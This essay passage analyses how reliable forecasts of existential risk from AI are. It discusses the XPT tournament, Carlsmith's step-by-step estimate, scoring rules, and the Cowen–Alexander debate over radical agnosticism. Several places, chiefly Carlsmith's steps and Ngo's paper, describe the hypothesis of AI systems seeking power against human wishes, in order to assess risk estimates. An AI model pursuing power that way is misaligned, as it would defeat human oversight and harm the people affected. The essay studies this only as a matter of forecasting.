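Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. The researchers think this would be strange if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less strange if people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

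Some participants thought the debate was too shallow to change minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread people's attention over too many questions. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though they were only a small fraction of the tournament's experts. Alexander, who quotes McCluskey's account in Astral Codex Ten, found it a good reason not to defer to the results. After thinking about the tournament, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still several times the AI experts' median.

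The institute tested the complaint about thin debate in a smaller project with 22 people. One group's typical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the other's was 0.1%. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, says in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024) that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but they barely changed their estimates. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the disagreement, but the best one would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

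Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. They also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI causes a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. So much of the apparent 250-fold disagreement about danger is about timing. Funders deciding what to pay for this decade still need to know the risk this century.

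Who took part may also have affected the estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The AI experts in the XPT were not a random sample of people who know about AI, so their 3% estimate is not a reliable measure of the whole field's opinion.

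The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a related survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. People may think of percentages as running from 1 to 99 and associate odds with lotteries. An institute employee replied in the comments that this probably affected the experts and superforecasters less, because they had more settled views or more practice with probability. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change the estimate by a factor of a thousand. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

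### No past cases and no tested theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is more basic than tournament design. To estimate a probability from the past, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of similar cases like the one Knight's insurer had for fires. For a Greek exit from the euro, which had never happened, Philip Tetlock suggested using failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. These comparisons are looser than the insurer's, but they still involve things governments ordinarily do.

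People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether engineers will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. They admit that the lack of a good reference class is a matter of degree, since every event is unique in some way. They argue that extinction from AI is so unlike past events that those events can offer insight but cannot support a numerical probability.

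The XPT's results fit this account quite well. Alexander observes that the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers when there was clear past data, such as on global temperatures or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They started to disagree about events that had never happened.

A forecaster without past cases can try to build the number from parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI, and Hadshar's notes give his first four steps, each conditional on the ones before. By 2070:

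1. People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a feasible cost: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build superficially attractive ones that do: 40%.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars: 65%.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%, and further steps bring Carlsmith's estimate of an existential catastrophe down to 5%. The breakdown lets a critic say which step she rejects, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable. A ten-point disagreement about any one of these steps would not be surprising, and the product would be 25% if all four probabilities were ten percentage points higher, or 6% if they were all ten points lower.

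Physics constrains the steps in an estimate of asteroid risk, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics for estimating AI risk. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this comparison much shakier than those about asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is still no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risks, even though European guidance asks developers to use "state of the art" ones.

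Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Hadshar's list ranges from Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120 to Ord's 10% over a similar period, which is 20,000 times as high. Differing definitions explain some of this spread, but surely not most of it. Within the XPT alone, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize governments' use of these forecasts because governments have to justify costly restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. That group includes philanthropists spending willing donors' money, so the essay supports Cowen less than its title suggests. It does support his point about fine-tuning, since a forecaster with no past cases and no tested model has little basis for adjusting an estimate.

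### When the calculation is wrong

Even an estimate with a careful model behind it can be wrong, and for very small risks that possibility may matter more than the model's answer. Ord, the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety case for particle colliders as their main example. If X is the catastrophe, then:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

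Here "sound" means that the argument behind the estimate is correct, and "flawed" means that it contains a serious mistake in its theory, model or arithmetic. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. The sound part contributes almost exactly one in a billion. The flawed part depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed:

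| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the first row, the overall risk is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake in the safety argument. A flawed argument doesn't make the disaster likely, though, because the collider may be safe even if the argument for its safety contains an error. The last row applies to someone who had excellent independent reasons to think the collider safe.

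The formula makes very low forecasts hard to defend. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. If there were a 1% chance that their reasoning was badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 1 in 1,000, the overall chance would be about 11 in a million. The same correction can lower a high forecast. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% for AI but thinks there is an even chance that his reasoning is flawed, with a 1% risk if it is, should estimate the risk at 5.5%.

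The two extra numbers are hard to estimate. An analyst can sometimes estimate the chance of a flaw from the rate at which scientists retract papers or correct calculations, but there is no similar source for the risk that remains if the argument fails. The corrected estimate is a guess, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, because no model can give the probability that the model itself is wrong. But leaving out the correction assumes that the model is certainly right, which is usually a worse guess.

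### Hazards missing from the list

All these methods require someone to identify the hazard first. Engineers in older fields can usually do that. In 1975 American nuclear regulators published a study that broke a reactor accident down into failures of particular parts and people, gave each a probability, and combined them. Jackson and colleagues note that this approach assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. They think the assumption fits poorly with AI systems that have very general abilities and work in open-ended settings.

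Knight worried about events without usable probabilities, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats events that nobody has even described as the central problem in estimating catastrophic harm from AI. The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that no one has yet thought of. It also borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen.

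The insurance models that these estimates build on calculate the expected yearly loss by multiplying the rate of each kind of event by its average damage, then adding the results. A kind of event missing from the model adds zero to the estimate, however likely or destructive it may be.

One proposed way to account for unimagined disasters is to write detailed disaster stories and have insurance underwriters price them. One team writes a scenario, and a separate group estimates its probability and the damage it would do. The first team combines these estimates with real-world events, publishes the result and writes another story. Each round identifies some events that were previously unimagined.

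American terrorism insurance already involves something similar. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers had to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims, given the wind on that day.

The exercise covers only part of what Carpenter and colleagues propose, because it involved estimating losses but not a probability. Probability is harder to estimate for a story this specific. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner at exactly that time is practically zero, so underwriters would again have to choose a reference class by deciding which similar attacks to include. Vivid detail can also mislead them, since people tend to find a detailed story more believable even though each extra detail can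 only make it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues hope that spelling out frightening stories will instead show underwriters how implausible some of them are.

However many stories the team writes, it can't know how much risk they leave out. Ord used his judgement to put unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. The XPT's superforecasters may also have allowed, without saying so, for dangers that the organisers hadn't listed. They estimated total extinction risk separately, and their median of 1% is about twice the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural hazards. Some of the gap may arise only because medians don't have to add up.

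About a fifth of Ord's total risk estimate comes from unforeseen risks, and donors cannot target a hazard that nobody has identified. Funding talent and institutions, as Cowen prefers, has an advantage here if the people and organisations he would fund are better than others at noticing new dangers.

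## Whether skill at such forecasts can be measured

A forecaster who has no past cases and no tested model can still point to her record, which is a good reason to trust her on ordinary questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, an analysis of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, finds that people who have been accurate tend to stay accurate. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

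In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build a track record of forecasting existential risk. They describe three barriers. Long-run forecasts take decades to score, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score them. Rare events happen so seldom that a long record gives little evidence of whether a forecaster's 1% should have been one in a million. Skill at one kind of question also may not carry over to another. For example, a superb record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

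Researchers have made some progress in dealing with the long wait for outcomes and the shortage of rare events to test forecasts against, but much less in finding out whether skill at other forecasts carries over to existential risk.

### Forecasts old enough to check

One way to avoid waiting is to score forecasts made decades ago. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives examples, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was fairly accurate. But it came without a probability, so we can't use it to measure calibration. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy adds that others depend on statistics that may no longer exist in reliable form.

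In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other educated forecasters for probabilities 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the scores in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The forecasters in both years estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion. Those in 1997 also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers wanted questions that were hard but not hopeless, so they left out countries like Iceland.

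| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, specialists | 23% | 24% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, others | 45% | 27% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than everyone else, and they were not just raising false alarms. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true average frequency of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over the others.

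This is thin evidence, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. Only four people counted as proliferation specialists in 1988, and 11 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, so 65% of answers were zero. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The study does refute the view that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but I wouldn't conclude much more than that from three countries.

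The same people also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to existential risk. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' forecasts for the next 100 years were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate doesn't help in choosing a number for the century.

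The specialists' lead would also have reversed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' average logarithmic score would then have been 3.21, worse than the others' 2.63. The actual scores were 0.09 and 0.21. Whoever gives a catastrophe the lowest probability gets the best score every year until it happens, so a funder who picks forecasters by their record on catastrophes will tend to pick the least worried ones.

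### The XPT's first results

Some of the XPT's questions run to 2100, but it also offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) summarises the first results. They cover 38 of 172 questions, presumably with each date and part of the contest's 59 questions counted separately.

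Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile of participants.

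However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions suited these rules, because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. That is a fair excuse, but forecasters who want to be paid for their judgement should be able to improve on such rules.

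Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat trend extrapolation.

Participants did worst on AI. Here are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
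|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the logarithmic scores are 3.77 for the superforecasters' figure and 2.45 for the experts'. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but only if the four outcomes were independent. They are far from independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that alone could explain all four results.

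Green technology, unlike AI, advanced more slowly than both groups forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. The overall tie between the two groups may partly reflect which questions the organisers asked.

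The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Skill could still be relevant. With 169 participants, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so a weak link could have been missed. And 38 questions, several of them about the same thing, are a poor measure of a person's skill, which makes any link look weaker than it is. But the accuracy scores so far don't help a funder decide whether the superforecasters' median of 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is the better estimate of AI extinction risk.

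More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. If he hasn't, their logarithmic scores, where lower is better, will be 0.01 and 0.09, and hardly anyone will change their mind. If he has, the scores will be 4.61 and 2.41.

### AI forecasts since the tournament

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. So far, the panelists seem to underestimate AI progress, as the XPT's participants did.

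In late 2025 LEAP asked experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute wrote up the survey in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. One reader of the write-up pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four leading models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. So the experts missed by about three problems, which sounds less dramatic than the equally accurate statement that GPT-5.2 reached their 2030 forecast four or five years early.

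A later survey asked experts and superforecasters to forecast AI "time horizons". An 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the median expert's year-end forecast.

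Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

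LEAP has also shown how easily a survey can produce a number that is hard to interpret. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. According to the EA Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* … (2025), the institute then reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that rapid progress is the best description. Grading that 23% as a probability would mean grading a forecast the person never made.

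### How many rare events it takes

Most questions in LEAP and the XPT are about events with a decent chance of happening. Existential risk forecasts often involve very small probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that nobody can check such probabilities.

Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and states it. G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so if the true chance is one in a million, she says 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor say each must answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, before F has a 95% chance of getting the better score. They conclude that a forecaster's systematic overestimation of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

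Their footnote explains the method. Write ε for G's floor, which here is 0.01. The forecasters disagree on only 1% of the questions, and even there G loses very little on average. The footnote says that her expected loss across all questions is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. Working out the integrals supplies the missing constants:

- Logarithmic rule: ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question
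- Brier rule: ε³/3, or about 0.00000033 per question

Luck has a much larger effect on the scores. The footnote puts the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under both rules. The exact values for F are 0.25 for the logarithmic rule and 0.039 for Brier. If F and G answer separate sets of *N* questions each, luck enters the comparison twice, and a normal approximation gives:

*N* ≈ 2 × 1.645² × variance / (expected loss)²

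The formula uses 1.645 because a normally distributed quantity stays within 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 95% of the time. It gives about 2 billion questions under the logarithmic rule and 2 trillion under Brier. Narayanan and Kapoor got their lower figures by dropping the constants and keeping only the powers of ε, 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion). On their own assumptions, then, skill is somewhat harder to measure than they say.

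But the assumption of separate questions does nearly all the work. Anyone who wanted to compare two forecasters would give them the same questions. Most of the luck comes from events with middling probabilities, and on those F and G give identical answers and get identical scores. When we subtract one score from the other, that luck disappears. The variance of the difference is only about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule, and luck now enters once:

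*N* ≈ 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

The Brier rule needs about 80,000. So roughly 100,000 shared questions are enough under either rule, instead of billions or trillions.

Only about 1,000 of those questions have true probabilities below 1%, and the other 99,000 contribute nothing to the comparison. An organiser who could identify the 1,000 in advance could run the test on them alone. About five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, but the order of magnitude is right.

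Cruder mistakes are even easier to catch. Suppose someone keeps giving 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million. If 300 such events are independent and none of them happens, her forecasts look doubtful, because a true 1% chance would produce that result only 5% of the time. Likewise, a hundred questions with no events would cast doubt on a forecaster who said 3% each time. But telling one in a million from one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 questions.

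Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that ordinary tournaments can't reveal the bias, because they contain few very unlikely events, but wrong that nobody could detect it. Detecting it would take many independent questions, which are hard to find. Asking whether each of a thousand banks will fail this year wouldn't provide them, because bank failures are correlated.

No person would enjoy answering even 1,000 questions, but AI forecasters can answer 100,000 for little money. Their developers can also give them only the information available at a past date and test them on what happened next, as Hindustan Times explains. So it may become possible to measure how well at least some forecasters handle small probabilities.

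Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that, because the logarithmic rule penalizes a mistaken zero so harshly, an unsure forecaster will play safe and report the high end of her range. They describe the rule more accurately in a footnote, where they note that it rewards reporting the mean of the range. Suppose a forecaster finds three values equally plausible: 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 100. The middle value is 0.1%, but the mean is about 1%, so she should report 1%. If she faced many such questions and her uncertainty was justified, about 1% of the events would happen. The higher number is an honest answer, though a reader who took it for her typical guess would think she was ten times more worried than she is.

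### Whether the skill carries over

A forecaster who passed a test of 1,000 unlikely events would have shown that she can estimate small probabilities for events of that sort. She might have learned that big insurers rarely collapse and quiet volcanoes rarely erupt, but this would not obviously help her estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

The evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over between domains is patchy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, concludes from earlier research that superforecasters in one domain are not necessarily superforecasters in another. It adds that even subject experts often forecast poorly in their own fields, which is consistent with the record of Tetlock's border specialists.

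AI forecasters, a more recent example, are now very good at ordinary questions. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots roughly tied with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, but a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good (p = 0.935).

The bots' success did not fully extend to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Scott Alexander's contacts at the institute expected gradual improvement. Still, questions about extinction differ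 from both ordinary and conditional election questions much more than those two differ from each other.

Researchers can test whether skill at forecasting elections carries over to epidemics by asking the same people about both and waiting for the outcomes, but they can't do this with human extinction. The best they can do is test skilled forecasters on events that increasingly resemble it, such as coups, famines and major industrial accidents, and see how quickly their advantage shrinks. If the advantage held up well, their extinction forecasts would deserve a bit more trust, though it would still be a guess that the skill extends to extinction itself.

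### Grading forecasters by one another

In 2022, Karger and colleagues described existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The XPT's reciprocal scoring deals with the slow feedback, because the organisers can calculate scores as soon as everyone has finished.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have validated the method in some real-world settings, including forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, where its forecasts were as good as those from traditional scoring. That is encouraging, but people who studied Covid-19 policies had plenty of evidence to work with.

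Reciprocal scoring fails when everyone shares the same mistake. Each person's estimate can be treated as the truth plus an error the whole group shares and an error of her own. The method encourages people to reduce their own errors, which make them worse at predicting the group, but gives them no reason to correct the shared one. If the true risk is 0.1% and everyone else has read the same alarming books and says 3%, someone who has worked out the right answer should still guess 3% if she wants the prize. The same thing happens if the true risk is 30% and everyone else is complacent.

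The XPT's Olympiad question shows that forecasters can make the same mistake. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an outcome that happened, and experts gave it 8.6%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for guessing those numbers. Taking medians has the same limitation. It improved the XPT's accuracy by removing errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes.

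### Reasons to state a number anyway

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, just in vaguer language, though she doesn't claim that anyone has proved their skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Her question is a good one because, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, nobody has shown any skill at estimating such things.

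Vague language is another problem. Hickman cites a study in which 23 NATO officers gave widely different probabilities for the same common phrases. Two officials could agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" while one means 30% and the other 3%.

She also values watching forecasts change. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but a Metaculus employee chose it, and the site's 2% forecast of an FTX default would have been less flattering. Forecasters could also follow the troops gathering at the border. An AI catastrophe might give equally clear signs, or it might give none that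 anyone recognises.

Hickman thinks people who are consistently surprised by AI progress should lose some credibility when they call AI all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree when the forecasts are about progress, since they approve of forecasting AI milestones, where a good record is evidence of future accuracy. It is harder to defend extending that credibility to forecasts of extinction now than when Hickman wrote, because the XPT has since found no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk.

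Her best argument is that numbers let people compare how they would react to news. A sceptic might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worrier at 10%. Both say they would become more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier gives it an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%. They now know which event would bring their views closer together.

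The sceptic's estimates are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it give a one-in-100,000 chance of both. Her overall estimate of catastrophe can't be lower than that, yet she says one in a million. She has to raise that estimate, or lower her estimate of either the chance of the attack or the chance of catastrophe after it. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said that a catastrophe was very unlikely and that an attack would make her somewhat more concerned.

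## When an unreliable forecast is still worth paying for

Nobody has shown skill at forecasting extinction, so any forecasts a funder buys could be badly wrong. They can still be worth paying for if they lead to better grants often enough to cover their cost. But even an excellent forecast has no value to a funder who would have made the same grant without it.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen came close to ignoring the numbers in March 2023, four months after his post about FTX. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that almost all living Americans have never lived through a truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring one. He compares AI to the printing press, which enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time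 had any real idea what was coming, and Cowen thinks people today are no better at predicting the medium- and long-term effects of AI.

He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also distrusts long arguments about the danger. Describing how the world might end is easier than describing how a transformed world would work, so he expects people who keep arguing to become more pessimistic whether or not the danger is real.

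Cowen thinks the old stability is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, so he would rather get the benefits of AI, with America in the lead, than hold back and perhaps go through the upheaval without them. He still favours work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. He has therefore funded work on one source of AI risk while rejecting specific forecasts of that risk.

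### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which describes the fallacy as arguing that since nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what to expect would be a poor reason to relax.

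Alexander tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work. The first appeals to a base rate, since people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions and none of them killed everyone. Alexander replies that about a dozen times in human evolution a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one, and each time the older one died out. He could get a base rate near 0% or near 100% depending on the comparison, and Cowen doesn't argue for either comparison.

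The second is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. Alexander points out that anyone could make the starship seem safer by thinking up more harmless reasons for its visit. The third is that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. He compares this to early claims that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, made before anyone had done the study.

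Cowen's text is closest to the second of these. He may well be right that each specific future is unlikely, but many different futures could end in extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely, detailed ways the century could go, and 100 of them end in extinction. Each has a probability of 0.1%, but the chance of extinction is 10%. To call extinction a distant possibility, Cowen needs some reason to think that few of the possible futures end that way, and being agnostic about the future doesn't give him one.

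Alexander's rule for total uncertainty has a similar problem. He says that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it 50%. That works for his example, "are bloxors greeblic?", because nobody knows what the words mean. With AI, someone with no information could give 50% each to extinction and survival, or 33% each to extinction, permanent dystopia and a good future. The answer depends on how they divide the possibilities, and he objects to the starship argument for the same reason. His own estimate of 33% comes from thinking about AI at length, not from this rule.

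Cowen called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is coming anyway, and his points about China and Knightian uncertainty. He also thought that people couldn't do much more to make AI safe until they had seen more progress. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that he replied again.

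The complaint is partly fair. If nobody can stop AI, or if stopping it in America would only give China the lead, the choice is between two uncertain futures, and it isn't enough to show that one of them is frightening. Cowen can argue this without assuming everything will be fine. But he does need some forecasts, namely that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation won't happen. He says no one is good at making such predictions about the medium- and long-term effects of a radical technology.

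A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* adds that people may be able to predict a technology's near effects even when they can't predict its distant ones. Nobody can foresee everything that nuclear power will do to society, but engineers can say that a particular reactor design might melt down. Some arguments about AI danger resemble the engineers' warning because they concern what a system would do soon after people switch it on.

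Cowen's best points also matter more to a government considering a halt than to a donor. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, a grant for alignment research looks more attractive, because the donor can't rely on someone else stopping it. She still needs a rough idea of the danger to decide how much to give. As Alexander complains, Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1%, 5% or 33%.

In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper in a leading journal with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and various experts for one and found nothing that qualified. He wrote that if the danger were really 99%, 80% or even 30%, surely someone could model the basic mechanics. He added that the lack of a paper did not make the claims wrong.

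Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers should have written more formal papers but doubted that a formal model would help much. He wrote his own paper to establish the idea that AI systems will seek power against human wishes as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would make investigating it a priority whether they put the probability at 10% or 90%. If he is right, nobody needs to pay for a forecast to distinguish between those probabilities.

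### What governments owe the public

A private donor can act on a forecast that would be a poor basis for a law. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecasts with betting odds on the Kentucky Derby. A tipster doesn't have to explain his odds, because people are free to ignore them. People aren't free to ignore a law, so a government has to give reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

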